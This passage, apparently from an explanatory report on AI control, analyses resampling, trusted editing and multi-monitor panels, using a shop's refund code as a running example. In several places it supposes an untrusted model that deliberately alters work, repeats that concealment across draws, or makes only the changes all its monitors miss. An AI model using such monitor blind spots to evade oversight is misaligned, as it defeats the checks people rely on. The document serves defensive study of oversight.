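| 2 | 40% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 64% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 72% | $8.81 |
| 50 | 81% | $43.95 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few programs. Agreement among the programs was only modestly reassuring. Across 16 models, the average error was 30% on these tasks overall and 19% on those where the programs never disagreed.

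The detection rate also depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. With ten programs per task, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81%. But if the overseer samples at a higher temperature than was used for the original work, the new answers no longer show how often the model departs from the task under its normal settings.

Agents can reach the same answer through different actions, so comparing their actions one by one would raise many false alarms. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required searching several documents. The models averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per question.

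Mehta then accepted an answer only when three runs agreed on it. For three of the models, this raised accuracy from 74–82% to 87–88%, but they answered only 54–62% of the questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Taking the majority answer on every question gained at most two points for any model, because an early mistake often led several runs to the same wrong answer. Agreement was therefore more useful for deciding which questions to escalate than for choosing the answer.

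### The arithmetic of repeated draws

Suppose the delivered refund code departs from the task by including the per-item limit, and each fresh draw independently repeats this departure with probability *p*. Five draws fail to expose it only if all of them repeat it, which happens with probability *p*⁵.

| Chance that one draw departs | Chance that all five depart | Chance that at least three depart |
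|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.999 |

Resampling almost always exposes a departure that occurs one time in five, but usually misses one that occurs 19 times in 20. The last column shows the chance of faulty code if the shop adopts the majority version. Voting reduces that chance from 20% to 6% when *p* is 0.2, but increases it from 80% to 94% when *p* is 0.8.

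When *p* is high, each extra draw adds little to the chance of seeing a sound program. If *p* is 0.95, the shop would need 59 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the model departs every time, no number of draws is enough.

The overseer can't tell from an average departure rate which of these situations applies. Suppose a model departs in 20% of its work. It might have a 20% chance of departing on every task, and five draws would then nearly always expose a departure. But if it always departs on one task in five and never on the others, resampling would expose nothing. The draws can agree even when all of them are wrong, so agreement shows only that the model is consistent.

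### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 fresh samples. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, so it was often worse than guessing. On errors that varied between samples, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. As models improve, resampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors. Mehta's results fit this pattern. Of the errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of the four models, 61% were consistent, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B.

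Written reasoning seems to make errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on five sets of questions, with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, by a median of 13 percentage points. This did little harm to majority voting overall, because the models also made fewer errors when they reasoned. But an overseer who investigates only disagreements would find a smaller share of the remaining errors.

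The level of agreement needed depends on how many wrong answers are plausible. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) points out that high agreement can be wrong only when a single wrong answer attracts most of the samples. If errors always split evenly among three wrong answers, none could exceed a third of the samples in the long run, so any answer with a larger share would be right. If there is only one likely wrong answer, no level of agreement proves that the answer is right. The refund rule is close to this case, because applying the limit to each item is the obvious misreading.

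A model can also repeat corner-cutting and concealment across draws. If the shop's three test orders reward the per-item loop, the same incentive applies to every draw. A model that deliberately weakens the limit may do so each time it reads the rule. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't address models that systematically mislead the user.

Changing the request between draws can reduce false agreement. Althoubi describes a study by Ding in which shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, which suggests that some of the earlier agreement came from the options' positions. The shop could reword its rule without changing the meaning, or leave out the visible test orders in some draws. It could also ask a different model, which helps more when the two models share fewer errors.

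### Compute, delay and honest variety

Generating the extra answers usually costs more than comparing them. In Bouchard and colleagues' Python tests, one GPT-4o answer cost about 0.4 cents, ten more cost 3.6 cents, and having a model compare them added 0.2 to 1 cent. Five extra answers worked nearly as well as ten in most settings and would cost about half as much.

Resampling only the suspicious steps takes much less computing than resampling every step. If an agent takes 200 steps that each need similar computing, and the overseer repeats 5% of them five times each, that adds 50 steps, or a quarter more computing. The five draws can run at the same time, so each check delays the agent by roughly the time of one step plus the comparison. But if the step changes a database, each draw needs its own copy of the database. A case that goes to a person may also wait for hours.

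Valid answers can also look suspicious when they vary from sample to sample. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the question "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers. A model that alternates between them gets a high entropy score without making an error. If the model is equally likely to give either answer, five samples will include both about 94% of the time.

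Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured the damage with 539 sets of related questions. They scored each method by how much accuracy improved when the model withheld its most uncertain answers, with 0 for withholding at random and 1 for a perfect ranking. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on questions with several acceptable answers. Mixing the single-answer questions with ones too vague to answer also lowered the score, to 0.444. Resampling a suspicious step carries the opposite risk, that the model may make the same unstated assumption in every sample.

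The shop can avoid many false alarms by comparing only what its specification determines. Five refund programs may store records and word messages differently, but they should make the same approval decisions. If they disagree about the Monday and Thursday returns, the shop should clarify its rule before asking for more code.

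## Having a trusted model rewrite the work

If the untrusted model applies the refund limit to each item every time it reads the shop's rule, asking it again won't help. The shop can instead use *trusted editing*, in which a trusted model corrects or rewrites the untrusted model's work before anyone uses it. The trusted model is usually the weaker of the two, but improving a nearly finished program is generally easier than writing one from scratch.

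Editing also requires less certainty than rejection. If a monitor rates a passage as mildly suspicious but can't identify a fault, an editor can still replace it, and nobody has to work out why the untrusted model wrote it.

### How much to rewrite

Suppose the delivered refund program has both of the faults described earlier: `approvals.py` applies the limit to each item, and `returns.py` puts every item in a parcel into its own order. The program also has a useful feature that the shop didn't ask for:

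```
pay(order, key=request.id)
```

The key stays the same when the program repeats a request. If the bank's reply gets lost and the program tries again, the bank recognises the key and doesn't pay twice. A weaker model might not have included this safeguard.

Suppose too that the monitor has marked only the loop in `approvals.py`. In a *correction*, the editor changes only the marked passage, so it can't repair faults the monitor missed. Here it replaces the loop with one line that adds up the order. This keeps the payment key, but it also leaves the fault in `returns.py`, which brings back the per-item limit.

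In a *full rewrite*, the editor rewrites every line but keeps the original's approach, with the same files and sequence of steps. This tends to remove a stray condition or a misleading function name. But the new `returns.py` will probably still take items out of the parcel one at a time, then check and pay for each, because that is part of the approach.

In a *rebuild*, the editor writes its own program from the shop's rule and consults the original only for details such as how to contact the bank.

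| | Per-item loop in `approvals.py` | One-item orders in `returns.py` | Payment key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Full rewrite | Removed, if the editor checks it against the rule | Probably kept | Probably kept |
| Rebuild | Removed, unless the editor copies it | Removed, unless the editor copies it | Lost, unless the editor copies it |

The last row shows that the editor can copy the stronger model's departures as well as its good ideas, which makes it hard to keep only the good ideas. The shop can reduce the risk of bad copying by having the editor write the approval check before it opens the original. The editor should then cite the part of the rule that calls for each thing it borrows, or put that thing on a list for a person to approve. The payment key would go on that list because the rule doesn't mention lost replies, and a programmer could approve it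 in a minute.

If the trusted model uses nothing from the untrusted model's work, it has done the whole task itself. That eliminates the risk from the untrusted model, but there was then no reason to use the untrusted model.

### When more rewriting makes things worse

The editor can make mistakes too, and has more chances to make them the more it writes. Let *p* be the chance that the original contains a departure, *k* the chance that a departure survives the edit, and *e* the chance that the editor adds a fault of its own. If these are independent, the chance that the edited work is faulty is

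1 − (1 − pk)(1 − e)

With invented values for *k* and *e*, the results are:

| | k | e | Faulty if p = 10% | Faulty if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 50% | 1% | 6% | 26% |
| Full rewrite | 30% | 4% | 7% | 18% |
| Rebuild | 5% | 12% | 12% | 14% |

When the original work is usually sound, correcting it leaves the fewest faults, and rebuilding it leaves more than not editing at all. When half the originals contain a departure, rebuilding leaves the fewest. These totals count all faults equally, which slightly understates the value of rebuilding. Most faults in a rebuild are the editor's honest mistakes, and ordinary tests are more likely to catch those than a departure designed to pass them.

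The relevant *p* is the one for work that reaches the editor. In the earlier example, 50 of the 59 pieces the monitor flagged were sound. If the editor fully rewrites all 59, it will add a fault to about two of the sound pieces.

The editor's instructions can make this worse. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies AI agents that damage correct work after somebody falsely tells them it is wrong. If the monitor has raised a false alarm, a request to "fix the approval fault" likewise tells the editor that correct work is wrong. It is safer to ask the editor to check the passage against the rule and return it unchanged if it complies.

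### Rebuilding suspicious files

Computer security has a similar practice, called *content disarm and reconstruction*, for files that arrive from outside an organisation. The software takes every file apart, keeps only the components that the organisation allows, and builds a new file from them. It does this without trying to decide whether the file is malicious, whereas a virus scanner looks for signs of malicious code and can miss code it doesn't recognise. The *Content Rebuild* entry in MITRE D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques, describes rebuilding a file according to its format's specification, so that anything the file doesn't refer to is left out.

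The New Zealand government's security manual, in GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), distinguishes sanitisation from conversion. Sanitisation removes or alters the active parts of a file, such as scripts, and leaves the rest as intact as possible, much like a correction. Conversion moves the content into another format, such as from Word to PDF or from an Excel spreadsheet to a plain table of values. The manual rates conversion as more secure and recommends sanitisation where conversion isn't appropriate.

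The extra security also makes the spreadsheet less useful. A plain table keeps the numbers but loses the formulas, so the recipient can no longer change a price and see the new total.

These methods protect the recipient's computer but do little to correct the file's content. If the spreadsheet contains a wrong total, the plain table will too. Converting the shop's staff procedure to a PDF would likewise preserve the phrase "the value of each item". An editor has to keep only what the shop's rule supports, and software can't determine that from the file format.

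### Checking one compiler with another

People can also use a rebuilt version to check the original, and then keep using the original. David A. Wheeler developed such a method for compilers, which turn source code into runnable programs.

The threat dates back to at least 1984, when the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how an attacker could alter a compiler so that it adds malicious code to certain programs, including new copies of itself (Schneier, 2006, *Countering "Trusting Trust"*). The compiler's source code can look clean, so even reading all of it would not reveal the attack.

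Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed a test that uses a second, trusted compiler:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the trusted compiler. This produces a new compiler, which should behave as the source code describes.
2. Use the new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

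The first translation will differ from the suspect compiler, because different compilers produce different machine instructions. But the new compiler should produce the same instructions as an untampered copy of the suspect one, since both are built from the same source code. The second translation should therefore match the suspect compiler exactly. Wheeler's later dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, concludes that if the two are identical, and certain other assumptions hold, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code. One assumption is that the trusted compiler doesn't insert the same malicious code. A mismatch is less conclusive, because an ordinary compiler defect can also cause one.

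The trusted compiler can be slow and produce clumsy programs, because it only has to translate one program correctly. A trusted model's reference version for the shop can also be slow and plain, because the shop can keep using the stronger model's faster program if the two agree.

The shop's comparison shows much less than Wheeler's, because two authors' refund programs will never match bit for bit and the shop can compare them only on the orders it tries. Even an exact match between compilers doesn't show whether the source code is good.

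### How models damage what they edit

Rewriting depends on an editor that can change one thing without damaging another. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a set of editing tasks from 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, music notation and Python code.

The tasks come in pairs, and the second task in each pair undoes the first. For example, a model receives a charity's accounts and splits them into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one list in date order. Perfect edits would restore the original, so the researchers could score the result without writing a correct answer for every task. They ran ten of these round trips in a row, for a total of 20 edits, and also gave the model related documents that it didn't need.

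Software then compared the content of the final document with that of the original. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score severely, while changing 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect it. The three best models scored as follows, where a large failure means a single round trip that lowered the score by at least ten points:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large failure within 2 edits | Within 20 edits |
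|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 13.9% | 55.2% |

These three lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 edits, and the average across all 19 models was about half. Large failures accounted for more than 80% of the loss in every model. Between these failures, models often restored the document almost perfectly, so an overseer who inspects a few edits and finds them flawless has little evidence that the next one will be.

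Weaker models damaged the work mostly by leaving content out. Omissions made up 70% to 73% of the damage by GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, compared with 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. Most of the Claude models' damage was content that was still there but wrong. A shop with a weak editor should therefore check for missing parts, such as the payment key. Comparing lists of the functions in both versions would reveal some of them.

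Python was the main exception. After 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98% on it, and Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later comment by the researchers, puts the average loss at under 1%. Models did worse on ordinary prose. This is a reason to trust an editor more with the refund code than with the staff procedure, but a low average loss is only limited reassurance, because a single extra zero can change a limit of 500 pounds to 5,000.

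Microsoft describes the benchmark as a stress test and says it shouldn't be taken as a measure of deployed systems, which can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools. When the researchers gave four GPT models basic tools for running code and handling files, the models lost about six points more than they did without them. But the setup was simple, and a better one might help.

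The method works only for reversible edits, and a low score doesn't show which half of a round trip went wrong. It can also give too high a score to a model that does only part of an edit, because a partial change is easier to undo. Laban and colleagues found partial attempts in about one in six steps.

### Newer models and single edits

The published DELEGATE-52 scores only cover models up to early 2026, and progress before then was fast. GPT 4o scored 14.7% after 20 edits, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. The leading models of late 2026 may well do much better.

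Other tests suggest that AI agents still can't edit documents reliably. *WordEval* (November 2026) tested eight agents on edits to Word documents. Many struggled even with single edits, and the strongest agent scored lower when it had to combine several. The documents were artificial, so the scores don't predict how often an agent would spoil an ordinary office file. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) grades edits to office files partly by whether the rest of the file stays intact. Even on its easy tasks, some edits scored 90 out of 100 but failed the strict check.

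A trusted editor may not be one of the newest models. If an organization trusts an older model because it is too weak to hide much, the older scores could describe that editor fairly well.

A single edit should lose much less than 25% of the content. The three best models lost between 3.2% and 5.8% in one round trip, so a single edit would lose about 1.6% to 2.9% if both halves did equal damage. The sudden failures matter more for the shop, because between 6.5% and 13.9% of runs had one in the first round trip.

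But many of those tasks involved reorganising a whole document, which is a much bigger job than replacing one loop. In tests with GPT 5.2, scores tended to be lower for splitting and merging than for changes to individual pieces of text, although the relationship was weak. GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents, scoring 97.3% after two edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1% on documents of about 10,000. Removing the unneeded documents usually helped as well.

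The shop should therefore give its editor only the rule and the relevant files. For a correction, the editor should return only the replacement passage, and ordinary software should insert it, so that the rest of the text stays exactly the same. The new passage can still break another part of the program that relies on it, so the shop has to test the whole program afterwards.

### Comparing the two versions

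The shop should keep the untouched original and run both versions on the same orders, including randomly generated ones. A few cases might come out like this:

| Case | Original | Edited version | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two items at £300 | No second approval | Second approval | The editor repaired a fault |
| One item at exactly £500 | No second approval | Second approval | The editor changed "above" to "at least" |
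| The bank's reply gets lost | Pays once | Pays twice | The editor left out the payment key |
| £300 on Monday and £300 on Thursday, same order | No second approval | No second approval | Both versions ignore earlier refunds |

A person, or a model other than the editor, should settle each difference by checking what the rule requires, because the editor might repeat its own misreading. The edited version is wrong here in two of the three cases where the versions disagree, so it shouldn't be accepted by default. The last case produces no difference, so only a test with an expected answer could expose it.

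Examining every difference usually takes less work than their number suggests, because many have the same cause. With the random orders described earlier, the per-item limit alone would produce about 64 differences in a thousand orders. A programmer can find the cause of one, fix it in a copy of the original, and run the comparison again. Any differences that remain, such as the order of exactly 500 pounds, must have another cause. The programmer might otherwise have missed that order among the 64.

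A rebuild will leave more differences to explain than a correction would, and not all of them can be settled by the rule, as Wang and colleagues found with agents' fixes. The shop should hold the affected refunds until it has clarified the rule.

People can compare the two versions of the staff procedure by working the same imaginary refunds through both. Asking a model how similar the texts are would be a poor substitute. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 rate how well edited documents preserved the originals' meaning. On the harder cases, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the content-based scores. Like other AI judges in the study, it tended to give high marks to documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

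When a difference between the original and the rewrite shows that the original broke the rule, the shop should check the untrusted model's other work for the same fault, including work that no monitor flagged, because the trusted model has repaired only the copy it received.

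## Using several monitors at once

One monitor may catch a fault that another misses, so the shop could have several monitors examine the same refund code. How much this helps depends on how the shop combines their verdicts and how often the monitors miss the same faults.

### Combining the verdicts

Suppose the shop has three monitors, each of which catches 60% of altered pieces and falsely flags 2% of sound ones. The shop could act when any monitor flags a piece, when at least two do, or only when all three do. If the monitors' errors are independent, all three miss an altered piece with probability 0.4³ = 6.4%, so acting on any flag catches 93.6% of altered pieces. All three pass a sound piece with probability 0.98³ = 94.1%, so the same rule falsely flags 5.9% of sound pieces.

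If the monitors always flag the same work, the second and third add nothing, and every rule gives a 60% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. Real monitors fall somewhere between always agreeing and being independent. The middle column below assumes that the three behave as one monitor on 40% of the work and independently on the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.4 between any two monitors' errors. Each cell lists the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

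| The shop acts when | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any monitor objects | 93.6%, 5.9% | 80.2%, 4.3% | 60%, 2% |
| At least two object | 64.8%, 0.1% | 62.9%, 0.9% | 60%, 2% |
| All three object | 21.6%, under 0.01% | 37.0%, 0.8% | 60%, 2% |

Majority voting mainly reduces false alarms. It hardly improves detection here, and it makes detection worse when each monitor catches less than half of the altered work. Three independent monitors that each detect 40% of it would detect only 35% by majority vote.

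Misses and false alarms can also overlap to different degrees. In the worst case, the monitors all miss the same altered work but raise false alarms on different pieces of sound work. The "any" rule then detects 60% of altered work with a false-alarm rate of 5.9%, so the shop does nearly three times as many needless inspections and catches no more altered work. To judge whether a second monitor is worthwhile, an overseer should measure how often both monitors miss the same altered work, not just how often they agree.

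If the monitors give suspicion scores, the shop can also average the scores and flag work above a threshold. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so the shop can lower the threshold without raising more false alarms. If each monitor's scores follow a bell curve, with the same spread for sound and altered work, averaging three independent scores raises detection from 60% to about 97% at the same 2% false-alarm rate. If the scores have a correlation of 0.4, detection rises to about 82%.

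Those figures assume that every monitor's score tends to rise on every altered piece. Suppose instead that one monitor tests the code with an order of two £300 items, detects the fault and gives a score of 9 out of 10, while two monitors that only read the code each give it 1. The average is 3.7, which could easily be below the threshold. Averaging suits monitors that look for faint signs in the same material, but when only one monitor has access to the relevant evidence, its flag should be enough.

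### What the jury theorem requires

The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, each member has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the members' errors are independent. Then the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

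If nine independent monitors each flagged 60% of altered work, a majority of them would flag 73% of it, and a majority of a thousand such monitors would flag nearly all of it. If each monitor flagged only 40%, a majority of nine would flag only 27%.

Keeping the monitors apart doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never influence one another can still make the same errors because of shared evidence, concepts or methods. A false comment above the refund loop, for instance, can mislead every monitor that reads it.

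A later version of the theorem allows for such common causes. It assumes that voters err independently only once the shared facts are fixed, and that these facts help voters more often than they mislead them. A larger group is still more accurate, but its accuracy approaches a limit below 100%, set by how often the shared facts favor the right answer. If the code's appearance misleads most readers in 40% of altered cases, the detection rate of a majority vote will approach about 60% as more readers are added.

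### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers once relied on a similar assumption of independence. In *N-version programming*, several people separately write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs written by students, nine from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the project with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared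 the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways that can happen. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 of those cases too. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

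About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove the mistakes that only one programmer makes and leave the faults that come from a difficulty in the problem itself. If so, monitors that examine work after it has passed its tests may face mainly the faults that they are most likely to miss together.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had limited their original conclusion to one small program, and they accepted that using several versions could still be useful, although less reliable than calculations that assume independence predict.

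### What nine judges are worth

AI models also share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families the same 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model had to decide whether the first sentence entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. This is similar to comparing the shop's rule with its staff procedure. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

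The *effective number of monitors* is the number of independent monitors that would carry as much information as the whole panel. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, Kohli uses a formula from survey sampling:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from how errors cancel in an average. The average of *k* independent scores has 1/*k* the variance of a single score. If the scores have correlation *r*, part of the error doesn't cancel, and the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k* times that of a single score. The effective number is the inverse of that fraction.

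The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

independent judges. Five of them were already worth about 1.96 on average. More judges with the same correlation could never take the number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge scored 84.2% and 91.2%, while the panel scored 77.7% and 88.7%. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because an overseer needs questions with known answers to identify the best judge.

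Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

More complex ways of combining the judges' votes made little difference. Giving more weight to accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement lowered it to 70.7%. Across four sets of questions, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which used the correlations between judges to set the weights, closed about 21% of the gap on one set but did worse than the majority vote on another.

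New prompts hardly changed the correlation either, except that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.456. The increase fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's own errors more alike.

Choosing judges from different companies did very little to reduce the correlation between them. The average correlation was 0.39 between model families and 0.44 within them. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

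Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. Judges who share a reasonable minority reading of such a pair are counted as sharing an error. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

### Stronger judges and larger panels

The overlap varies a good deal between panels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten judges that had to pick the better of two answers. The judges were five small open models, each used with two prompts. Their average correlation was 0.206, so the ten were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges.

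The errors of more capable models overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91% to 93% of the pairs correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.41 independent monitors. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among three Gemini models.

The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the small models made many more errors, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

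The effective number can rise while a panel gets worse, because a single average can hide a group of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers on pairs where judges biased by answer order already favoured the wrong one. As the share of reversed pairs rose to 20%, the correlation among the judges' votes fell and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority was wrong more often.

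*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Their majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. The vote still beat the average model, which scored about 0.75, so a panel is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best.

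Manrique and colleagues also report that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. They conclude that the group "knows" the answers but can't recover them by voting. The figure is weak evidence for this, because each question had four options, and 15 random guesses would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

Some panels outperform their best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was worth only about 2.6 independent judges but outperformed each of the 21. The effective number of independent judges measures how much errors cancel, and doesn't by itself predict whether a majority vote will beat the best member.

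The same limit applies to averaged scores. The correlations among 13 judges in *RoPoLL* (2026) ranged from 0.49 to 0.71 depending on the data, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1.4 to 2.0 independent ones.

Letting monitors discuss their verdicts doesn't reliably help. In Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava's *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct and then criticised one another's verdicts. This debate lowered accuracy in every arrangement tested. Recording each monitor's verdict before any discussion is safer.

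An overseer can also examine where the monitors disagree instead of counting their votes. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) find the step where several models' reasoning diverges and have another model compare the evidence on each side. With small models, this was about three percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. If one monitor approves the refund code because "the limit is £500" and another objects because "the limit applies to each item", a person can settle it by reading the words "per order". The method works only if at least one monitor notices the problem.

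### From judging to monitoring

Most of these studies score panels by majority vote on questions where right and wrong answers are both common. But an overseer who acts on a flag from any monitor cares mainly about altered work that no monitor flags.

Zhou and Lin (2026) measured something close to this in *JuryProbe*. They took true factual claims and changed a number or a name in each, as in changing the shop's limit from 500 to 5,000 pounds. Three small open models then judged the claims from memory. The correlation between their misses was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names. All three models accepted 15.9% of the number-changed claims that a stronger model could recognise as false, about three times the share expected if their misses were independent.

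Rejecting a claim when any judge objected, rather than when at least two did, raised the detection rate for changed numbers from 57% to 80%. It also raised the false-alarm rate from 42% to 73%.

The same three judges did far better when they had a trusted source text. In the held-out tests, they caught every changed number and name by majority vote, with no false alarms. The comparison was easy because the source directly contradicted the altered claim. On a separate set of claims that contradicted themselves, the judges accepted 14% of the false ones when they had source texts and about 1% when they didn't, perhaps because the source distracted them from the claim's own logic.

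The shop's monitors have the rule as a source text, so they may share fewer misses than judges who work from memory. But a per-item loop contradicts the words "per order" less plainly than one date contradicts another.

Kohli lists code review among the tasks that the nine-judge study did not test. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) later had seven models judge 3,241 programs, and together they were equivalent to 2.61 independent judges. The overlap between judges therefore extends to code, at least when models wrote the programs without being told to deceive.

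A panel of monitors that is good at catching honest mistakes may still fail when an untrusted model hides changes to the task. If the model could guess which changes all the monitors miss, it could make only those.

### Different makers or different evidence

Based on the statistics, the shop may gain more from monitors that are given different information than from monitors built by different companies. Suppose that 60% of altered work looks wrong to a careful reader and the other 40% looks sound. Each monitor that reads the code catches 90% of the first kind and 15% of the second, so it still catches 60% overall.

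Even if the monitors' remaining errors are independent, their misses have a correlation of 0.56, because most of the misses fall on work that looks sound. If work is flagged whenever any of three monitors objects, they detect 75% of cases, rather than the 93.6% they would detect if their misses were independent. Buying the third monitor from a different company may change which other errors it makes, but the code will look just as sound.

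Suppose the shop keeps one reader and adds a monitor that runs random orders. This monitor also detects 60% of altered work, but its success doesn't depend on how the code looks. Together, the two detect 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. The shop would need six readers to match that. If every monitor has an independent false-alarm rate of 2%, the six readers would flag 11.4% of sound work, while this pair would flag 4.0%. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning trace could supply a third kind of evidence.

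Some findings support this argument. When Zhou and Lin's judges received new evidence, they stopped accepting the same altered numbers, although the models hadn't changed. A new kind of judge may not help if it sees the same material. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 answers that a decision model, a different kind of judge from a language model, got confidently wrong. On 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

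But different evidence doesn't guarantee different errors. A fault that appears only in an unusual case can be hard both to notice in the code and to expose with a few tests. Shu replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests, and the effective number fell only from 2.61 to 2.57. On these tasks, the tests' errors were about as correlated with the judges' errors (0.31) as the judges' errors were with one another (0.28). On a second, harder set of tasks, the tests' errors were almost uncorrelated with the judges' errors (−0.04), while the judges' errors were still correlated with one another (0.26).

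Accuracy on the first set of tasks nevertheless rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. The whole gain came from the 16% of programs on which the judges had split four to three, because replacing one vote with a test result can't change any other outcome. If five judges approve a faulty program, for example, they outvote a failed test. The tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, better than any version of the panel. Shu took the tests from the same suite that defined the right answer, so they could never reject a correct program, and ordinary tests may do worse. Still, the result is a good reason not to count a test run as just one vote among many.

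A direct experiment would use models from two companies and give each model either the code or the results of running it. Researchers could then compare two pairs of monitors:

- models from different companies that both read the code
- two copies of one company's model, where one reads the code and the other sees the results of running it

The monitors should have similar detection and false-alarm rates, so that neither pair does better just because it contains a better monitor. Researchers would then measure how much altered work both monitors in a pair miss. In the invented example, two readers would both miss 29.5% of it, while a reader and a runner would both miss 16%. About 200 altered pieces would usually be enough to detect this difference. If the pair from different companies missed less, the argument for different evidence would be wrong for that kind of work.

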